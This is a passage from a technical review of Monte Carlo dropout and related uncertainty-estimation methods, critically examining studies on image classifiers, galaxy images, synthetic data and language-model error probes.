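Ray also tested CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each embedding towards the centre of its class. It tightened the clusters but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. He concludes that forcing tighter clusters harms detection. The evidence for this is weak because he trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Over five runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If both versions vary this much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.012, about the same as the 0.011 drop he found.

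His explanation is also doubtful. He suggests that CenterLoss leaves less room between the classes, so unfamiliar inputs that fall there appear closer to familiar ones. But in his measurements, the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5. A point halfway between two class centres would then be 3.75 spreads from each instead of 1.25, which should make it easier to detect. Feature collapse is a more plausible cause, since a network that maps every cat-like image close to the cat centre may also map unfamiliar animals there. However, contrastive training also tightens the classes, and Sun and colleagues found that it improved detection considerably.

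### Unfamiliar galaxies

Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) tested dropout on near unfamiliar inputs from a practical problem, sorting galaxies by shape. They trained ResNet-34 networks on about 18,000 telescope images in nine classes, such as round, ringed and cigar-shaped galaxies. The unfamiliar images came from the same survey and showed shapes left out of training, including merging and irregular galaxies.

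The baseline was an ordinary softmax classifier. A second network used IsoMaxPlus, a training loss that bases each class probability on the distance from the embedding to a learned class centre. A third combined IsoMaxPlus with 50 dropout passes. The calibration errors were 0.0095 for the baseline, 0.0026 for IsoMaxPlus and 0.0033 for the combination.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that dropout further improves calibration, but their error was slightly higher with dropout than with IsoMaxPlus alone. The difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small to matter in practice. They also didn't test dropout with an ordinary softmax, so their results don't show whether it helps a classifier that IsoMaxPlus hasn't already improved.

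They report that IsoMaxPlus identified nearly 90% more unfamiliar galaxies than the baseline at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. They attribute the increase to IsoMaxPlus and say that dropout makes the uncertainty estimates more stable. They also cite the lower calibration error as further support for detection, but good calibration on familiar galaxies is not evidence that a score can pick out mergers.

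### A score based on the Dirichlet distribution

Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, kept the dropout passes but changed the score. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, and its strength $S$ determines how closely the lists cluster around their average. They estimate $S$ from the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the predicted class's probability over the passes:

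$$S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\text{number of classes}}{|S|}$$

With ten classes, $m = 0.9$ and $v = 0.01$, $S$ is 8 and the score is 1.25. If $v$ falls to 0.001, $S$ rises to 89 and the score falls to 0.11. The score compares the variance between passes with the variance of the predicted label, so it still measures disagreement between passes.

They tested it with 100 passes on MNIST, using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs, and on the *Titanic* passenger list, using records of forest fires. Both unfamiliar sets are far from the training data. The median MNIST score was 0.33 for ordinary test digits and 19.19 for clothing. The method was much worse at detecting noise. Adding enough noise to the digits to reduce accuracy from 99% to 10%, which is chance, raised the median only to 0.53. Noise in the *Titanic* data lowered accuracy from 78% to 63% but raised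 the median score only from 0.026 to 0.028.

The median score for the forest-fire records was 2.0, which looks like a clear detection but may be a numerical artifact. With two classes, a score of 2 means that $|S|$ is 1. If every pass gave the same class a probability of 1, both $m(1-m)$ and $v$ would be zero. A program that adds a tiny constant to $v$ to avoid dividing by zero would then return $S = -1$ and a score of exactly 2, so complete agreement would look like high uncertainty. Hoblos and colleagues don't report the probabilities for these records, so the passes may really have disagreed. But ReLU networks tend to be extremely confident far from the training data, so an artifact is plausible.

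The *Titanic* comparison included two evidential networks, which learn a Dirichlet distribution directly and need only one pass. Their median uncertainty fell from more than 0.5 to about 0.01 or less on the forest-fire records. Hoblos and colleagues did not compare their score with mutual information or the plain variance between passes, although they could have calculated both from the same passes. They also reported medians instead of AUROCs, so the results don't show how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

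### Two classes of points in a plane

*Calibrated and uncertain?* compared six methods on artificial data, for which the true probability of each class is known everywhere. The two classes were clouds of points around the same centre, one wider than the other. Almost all the training points lay within a radius of about 30 in one dataset and 20 in the other. The unfamiliar points lay at radii of 80 to 120, which the paper calls near, and 700 to 1,000, which it calls far. Both sets are plainly outside the training data.

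The methods compared were Monte Carlo dropout, two kinds of ensemble, an evidential network, and two Bayesian models without a neural network (a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture). The Dirichlet process mixture estimates the density of the inputs as well as the classes. The dropout network had three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units and a drop rate of 0.3. The score was the standard deviation of the class probability.

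All six methods were fairly well calibrated on familiar points. But on both unfamiliar sets, the dropout network was almost completely certain, with an average standard deviation near zero. The ensembles were nearly always just as certain. Different starting weights, like different dropout masks, help only if they make the networks predict different classes far from the data. The Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty on these sets.

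The networks' certainty may have been right. Under the formula that generated the data, the wider class dominates at large distances, and at a radius of 80 the other class has a probability of less than one in ten million. The test therefore shows that the spread doesn't reflect a lack of data, but it doesn't show that the spread misses errors. In a second experiment, the two classes had identical distributions, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the dropout networks and ensembles still gave probabilities that varied greatly with the direction of the point and the training settings. Only the Dirichlet process mixture combined probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty there.

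The paper also tested whether other settings would make dropout more uncertain far from the data. Drop rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave similar results, except in the smallest networks. Some of those were uncertain there, but they also fitted the familiar data worst. The number of passes didn't matter either, as expected when nearly every mask gives the same extreme probability. With tanh units, ensembles sometimes became more uncertain far from the data, but dropout showed no clear increase.

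### Results by task

The table lists the evidence for each task, including some results from earlier sections. The heavy-rain figures come from Diet and colleagues' driving-scene tests.

| Method | Spotting errors on familiar data | Calibration under corruption | Flagging unfamiliar inputs (Ray's AUROC, near / house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Flags close calls but misses confident mistakes | Error of 0.032 in heavy rain | 0.827 / 0.859 |
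| Monte Carlo dropout | AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 for wrong pixels in a segmentation test, depending on placement | Error of 0.028 in heavy rain with dropout everywhere, but lower accuracy | 0.839 / 0.875 |
| Separate ensemble | Better calibrated than dropout in active learning, which is only indirect evidence | Better than Bayesian networks, according to Fort and colleagues | 0.878 / 0.877 |
| Hidden-representation scores | Class densities in deep layers work about as well as established methods, according to Postels and colleagues | Distances give no class probabilities to calibrate | 0.575 / 0.607 for the last layer, 0.908 / 0.937 for Ray's method |

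The columns come from different studies, so they can't be combined into an overall ranking.

### Where the comparisons are unfair to dropout

Ray's comparison is the least favourable to dropout. He tested dropout with one drop rate, one placement and one score, and tuned none of them. For his own method, he tested four versions and kept the one with the best AUROC on the same unfamiliar images used in the final comparison. He also trained its scoring network on some unfamiliar images, which the dropout score never used. A fairer test would train a similar scoring network on the same images, with the mutual information from the dropout passes as its input.

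The galaxy study doesn't state the drop rate or which layers had dropout, so readers can't judge whether another setting would have worked better. The drop rate is unlikely to explain the failure on points in a plane, because that paper tried three rates and several network sizes, and selected settings for all the neural networks by their results on familiar data. Dropout placement may still matter there, or predictions made with different dropout masks might differ more on larger inputs such as photographs.

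Comparisons with ensembles usually ignore the difference in computation. Ray's 20 passes take hardly more computation than one ordinary pass because dropout is applied only before the last layer, while the ensemble needed five full passes and five training runs. Among methods that need a similar amount of computation, dropout's competitors are softmax confidence and the distance scores. If there is enough computation for five training runs, each of the five networks could also have dropout, and their passes could be pooled, as Smith and Gal did with several dropout networks.

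## Dropout and internal uncertainty signals in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then picking a token. Disagreement between dropout passes is harder to interpret in a language model than in an image classifier, because the output is a sequence instead of a label. Developers also seem to have trained most recent large models without dropout.

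### Where the masks can go

A transformer carries one vector per token through a stack of blocks. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as the only channel between the parts of the network. Each block adds two updates to it. Attention heads collect information from the current and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Dropout can act in four places:

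- **Token embeddings.** Masks on the input vectors affect every later layer.
- **Attention weights.** Masks remove some tokens from the average that a head computes.
- **Feed-forward layers.** Masks remove hidden units or parts of the output.
- **Residual branches.** Masks act on an update just before the network adds it to the residual stream, which causes the normalization mismatch described earlier.

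An attention head's output is a weighted average $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is a vector computed from token $i$ and the weights $a_i$ add up to one. Dropout on the weights gives each coordinate of the output a variance of $\frac{p}{k}\sum_i a_i^2 v_i^2$, where $p$ is the drop rate and $k = 1 - p$. At a drop rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is 33% of the output if the head puts all its weight on one token, and 3.3% if it spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens with equal values. The noise therefore depends on how concentrated the attention is, which may be unrelated to uncertainty.

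*UAT-LITE* (2026) applies dropout to a pretrained transformer at rates of 0.1 for embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for feed-forward layers. Stochastic depth instead drops whole layers. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) studies this for training large models, partly because the trained model can then also run with fewer layers.

### Tokens, sequences and meanings

The simplest score applies to single tokens. Every pass uses the same fixed text and gives a distribution for the next token at each position, so the usual mutual information formula works with the vocabulary as the classes. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) does this with 100 passes at a drop rate of 0.1. It finds that the epistemic score rises with the drop rate, as expected, but a score that measured only the damage done by the masks would also rise.

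The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Small differences between passes compound over a long answer. If one pass gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.95 and another gives each 0.90, the answer's probability is 0.36 on the first pass and 0.12 on the second. Raw sequence scores for short and long answers therefore aren't comparable.

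Two answers can also be worded differently but mean the same thing. Semantic entropy handles this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think". Suppose ten samples contain four answers of "Paris", three of "It's Paris", two of "Paris, I think" and one of "Lyon". The entropy is 1.28 over the wordings but 0.33 over the meanings.

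A language model's sampled answers can agree in meaning and still be wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of a small model whose answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, even though its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

### Random masks and random words

Sampled answers can vary because the masks change or because the program picks words at random. Suppose a prompt asks for a fruit, and every mask gives "apple" and "pear" a probability of 0.5. The answers vary, but the mutual information is zero. Now suppose half the masks give "apple" a probability of 0.99 and the other half give "pear" 0.99. With a new mask for each answer, the two fruits still come up equally often, but the mutual information is 0.64. Telling these cases apart requires either the token probabilities or several answers from each mask, so it can't be done by sampling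 words from a fixed model.

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) combines the two sources of uncertainty. The method adds noise to feed-forward activations, samples words as usual and computes the entropy of the answers. It uses the same noise in every selected layer because independent noise in each layer might cancel out across the skip connections. The score measures total uncertainty, so it may help find errors, but it does not show which kind of uncertainty caused them.

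The dropout mask should stay fixed for the whole of each answer, because the Bayesian predictive integral averages over settings of the weights. Ordinary dropout layers draw new masks at every generation step, which mixes many thinned networks within a single answer. A program can avoid this by storing the random seed and regenerating the mask. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) requires masks that can be replayed this way, though it uses them to train a model rather than to measure uncertainty.

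### Which language models train with dropout

According to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, earlier models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, while the developers of LLaMA report no dropout. Large models are now usually trained on each text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it, and dropout has little overfitting to prevent.

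Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps in this setting. They trained BERT-base and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at drop rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They also tried using dropout for only the first 35% of training. The models trained without any dropout predicted text best. They also did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

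The evidence on whether current models were trained with dropout is indirect. *Don't Drop Dropout* describes dropout as largely abandoned in large language models, and *Dropout-GRPO* names Qwen2.5 as an example of models trained at scales where developers often disable it. These general statements about practice don't establish the drop rate of any particular model from 2025 or 2026. A technical report that doesn't mention dropout doesn't prove that the model was trained without it either. Still, it is reasonable to assume that a recent model was pretrained without dropout unless its developer says otherwise.

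Fine-tuning may use dropout even when pretraining does not. Liu and colleagues turned dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT for question answering because they trained on the data more than once. The weights of such a model may have adapted somewhat to dropout masks, but only on the fine-tuning data.

### Masks in a model trained without them

The variational argument applies only to networks trained with dropout. Training without dropout fits a single setting of the weights. Adding dropout masks afterwards defines a distribution over weights, but training has not fitted that distribution to the data, and the data do not determine the drop rate.

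When a model is trained without dropout, the spread between dropout passes can be arbitrary. Suppose a model outputs the sum of two weights, and the correct output is 10. Without dropout, the weights (5, 5) and (100, −90) are both correct. At a drop rate of 0.1, with surviving weights divided by 0.9, the standard deviation between passes is 2.4 for the first pair and 45 for the second. Dropout training would strongly favour (5, 5), because its loss includes the variance between passes. Ordinary training without weight decay favours neither pair, so a large spread may only mean that training ended at the second pair.

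*Distilling What Matters* (2026) switches on attention dropout at a rate of 0.1 in models that ship with dropout disabled, and uses the mutual information for each token as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Dropout guarantees that the forward passes differ, but not that they differ where the training data didn't determine the answer.

Sensitivity to dropout could still be a useful warning of errors. A network may still retrieve a fact under dropout if it stores that fact in several places, but it may lose one that it rarely saw in training. This is a hypothesis about how networks store information, and it needs testing against real errors.

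### Tests on encoders and generative models

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) ran 100 dropout passes on each of 19 models, which had roughly 4 million to 355 million parameters. Most were encoders such as BERT, which process a whole text at once, and five were small generative models. They fine-tuned each model to judge whether an answer to a factual question was right and whether a continuation of an everyday scene was the real one. Half the examples were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The table gives accuracies averaged over the models.

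| Attention drop rate | Feed-forward drop rate | Factual answers | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout harms memory but hardly affects reasoning. The continuation scores can't support this, because they were already at chance without dropout, so dropout couldn't lower them further. The factual scores show that the models tolerated a dropout rate of 0.1 far better than 0.6, and that heavy masking did somewhat more harm in the feed-forward layers than in attention.

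They also report that 10 of the 19 models were more accurate without dropout than at the 0.1 rate. This comparison is unfair to Monte Carlo dropout because they averaged the accuracies of separate passes, whereas the method averages the predictions before scoring them. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model already trained for question answering fell from 0.735 to 0.497 with dropout, which they attribute to fragile, specialised representations. But 0.1 is a common dropout rate for training these models, so a fall to chance may point to a fault in the procedure.

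Other results raise the same suspicion. ALBERT's accuracy varied between passes that should have been deterministic, so some randomness was evidently still active. GPT-Neo's accuracy didn't vary at all with dropout supposedly active. Caiado and Hahsler read this as stability, but it would also happen if dropout had been left off by mistake. The study measures how well accuracy holds up under dropout, not whether disagreement between passes identifies wrong answers.

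To be useful for generated text, dropout would have to improve on simpler scores. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares the probability of the answer, semantic entropy and two probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states. On medical questions, semantic entropy did best on all four performance measures. On one measure, where higher is better, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the better probe and 0.62 for answer probability. Semantic entropy needs several extra answers per question, so it takes about as much computation as dropout passes.

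A fair test would give dropout the same number of generated answers as semantic entropy and compare how many errors each method finds. Caiado and Hahsler's classification tasks can't show which method would find more, and the largest recent comparison of probes, described below, doesn't include Monte Carlo dropout. The case for using dropout this way on recent generative models therefore rests mostly on results from other kinds of network.

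### Training probes on a damaged model

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) uses dropout to damage a model until it fails on questions it could otherwise answer. The wrong answers are needed to train a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is right. If the undamaged model gets nearly every available training question right, a probe trained on its answers learns to be confident about everything.

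One study used 1,000 easy multiple-choice questions, half from the science dataset SciQ and half from CommonsenseQA, all of which a smaller model had answered correctly. It added dropout to the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, recorded the hidden states, and trained a linear probe to predict which answers were right. It then applied the probe to the original model with dropout off. This isn't Monte Carlo dropout, because the final score comes from one deterministic pass rather than a comparison of several passes.

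Some probes use the hidden state just after the question, and others use the one after the answer. Hager and colleagues chose the dropout rate using only easy questions, taking the rate that made the probe's predictions vary most. This gave 0.16 for Llama, 0.14 for Phi-4 and 0.10 for Gemma.

They compared dropout with an ordinary probe, trained on the undamaged model, and with unlearning, which damages a model by training it to do worse on chosen examples. The hard tests were 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and the science and technical questions of MMLU-Pro. Their main measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Each cell gives the scores for the ordinary probe, unlearning and dropout, in that order.

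| Test and model | Accuracy | Brier, probe before answer | Brier, probe after answer | AUROC, probe after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama | 0.247 | 0.719 / 0.490 / 0.267 | 0.494 / 0.320 / 0.227 | 0.685 / 0.532 / 0.624 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 0.551 | 0.312 / 0.314 / 0.300 | 0.396 / 0.323 / 0.292 | 0.591 / 0.582 / 0.574 |
| GPQA, Gemma | 0.323 | 0.663 / 0.605 / 0.585 | 0.598 / 0.330 / 0.531 | 0.486 / 0.417 / 0.529 |
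| MMLU-Pro, Llama | 0.366 | 0.552 / 0.376 / 0.252 | 0.423 / 0.281 / 0.219 | 0.741 / 0.631 / 0.708 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 0.680 | 0.219 / 0.225 / 0.241 | 0.265 / 0.206 / 0.206 | 0.683 / 0.719 / 0.655 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma | 0.526 | 0.453 / 0.409 / 0.365 | 0.387 / 0.269 / 0.301 | 0.732 / 0.676 / 0.694 |

Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of the 12 settings, mostly through better calibration. For Llama on GPQA, the probe given only the question had a calibration error of 0.728 with ordinary training and 0.275 with dropout. Since Llama got only a quarter of these questions right, the probe's average confidence with ordinary training must have been about 97%.

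On ARC-Easy, a set of easy school science questions, however, dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six settings. Phi-4 answered 98% of these questions correctly, but the dropout probe applied to its internal state before the answer gave an average confidence of only about 71%. Unlearning did better than dropout in most of these settings, though it takes much more computation.

Placement made a large difference on Llama-8B, the only model on which Hager and colleagues compared attention with feed-forward dropout. These are Brier scores:

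| Test and probe | Ordinary probe | Attention dropout | Feed-forward dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, before answer | 0.719 | 0.267 | 0.550 |
| GPQA, after answer | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.242 |
| MMLU-Pro, before answer | 0.552 | 0.252 | 0.397 |
| MMLU-Pro, after answer | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.233 |

One suggested explanation is that noise added earlier, and then processed normally, resembles real uncertainty more closely. This explanation is incomplete because attention and feed-forward layers alternate throughout the network, so most attention layers come after some feed-forward ones. The same dropout rate also adds different amounts of noise in the two types of layer.

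### Does artificial uncertainty resemble the real kind?

Hager and colleagues take the better scores as evidence that it does. A simpler explanation is that the dropout probes are just less confident, which helps on any test where the model often fails. Predicting a 50% chance of being right for every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, with no probe and no hard training data. The dropout probes beat this score in only four of the 12 hard settings. A constant guess equal to the model's true accuracy on each test, which nobody would know in advance, beats the probes in ten of the 12. On easy questions the dropout probes are far better than a constant 50% guess, so they do adjust to difficulty, but not enough.

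AUROC is a better test of whether damage produces the same internal signs as real ignorance, because lowering every confidence by the same rule doesn't change it. If the signs were the same, the dropout probes should be better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Their AUROC averages 0.586 over the 12 hard settings, compared with 0.591 for the ordinary probes. It rose in six settings and fell in six, and five of the six falls were in probes that read the state after the answer. There is no sign of an overall gain, though differences of 0.05 on GPQA could easily be chance, since that test has only 198 questions.

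After the answer, every dropout probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on hard questions, so signs of error learned from a damaged model do carry over to real errors in the intact one. But the ordinary probes, which learned from the few mistakes left in their easy training data, did slightly better after the answer, with an average AUROC of 0.653 compared with 0.631 for the dropout probes, although the ordinary probe for Gemma fell below 0.5 on GPQA. To show that dropout does more than make a probe cautious, the study would need to compare dropout probes with an ordinary probe adjusted only to be less confident.

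Hager and colleagues tested one alternative, training probes to recognise ambiguous questions. This improved the Brier score in eight of 12 settings but lowered the average AUROC to 0.546. They conclude that ambiguity is a poor substitute for missing knowledge. That may be right, but the ambiguous questions came from Wikipedia instead of science tests, and the probes learned to predict ambiguity instead of errors, so the setups differed in more than the kind of uncertainty.

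### Probes on new subjects

Probes trained on real errors work well on familiar kinds of question. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 types of feature from five models on seven question sets. Simple linear probes on hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough to reach most of the performance. The probes did clearly worse on question sets they weren't trained on, especially when the format changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Performance dropped less with more compact features, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens.

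Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes and moved the training data further from the test in steps. They measured how well each score rejects bad answers, where 1 is the best possible ranking and 0 is chance. These are their results on short answers for a probe on a middle layer:

| Training data for the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
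|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No training, sequence probability only | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Sequence probability, the probability the model assigns to its answer, needs no training and beat this probe in every row except Llama's first. On long answers, the Llama probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and sequence probability was no better than chance. The drop depends partly on the automatic grader that decides which answers are good. The probe kept more of its performance when a language model was the judge.

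The choice of layer made little difference on familiar data but a large one on unfamiliar data. In a smaller set of tests, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 on familiar data and last-layer probes 0.52. The scores fell to 0.29 and 0.17 when the probes were trained on several other datasets that included the same task, and to 0.25 and −0.05 when they were trained only on a different task. New probes trained on the new data worked again, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness, but the direction that separated right from wrong answers had changed. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, tried to fix this by adding features that don't depend on the dataset, but these didn't consistently help.

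A low probe score therefore isn't a reliable sign of an unfamiliar question, because the probe learned to predict errors on one kind of question and has to extrapolate to others. Distance in the hidden states may be more useful for deciding when to ignore the probe. Stacey and colleagues tested this by shifting gradually from the probe to sequence probability as the Mahalanobis distance from the training data increased. On short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 in the three most distant settings, the same as sequence probability alone. The method can't yet score questions one at a time, because it ranks them against the rest of the test set. It also failed on long answers, where sequence probability wasn't a useful fallback.
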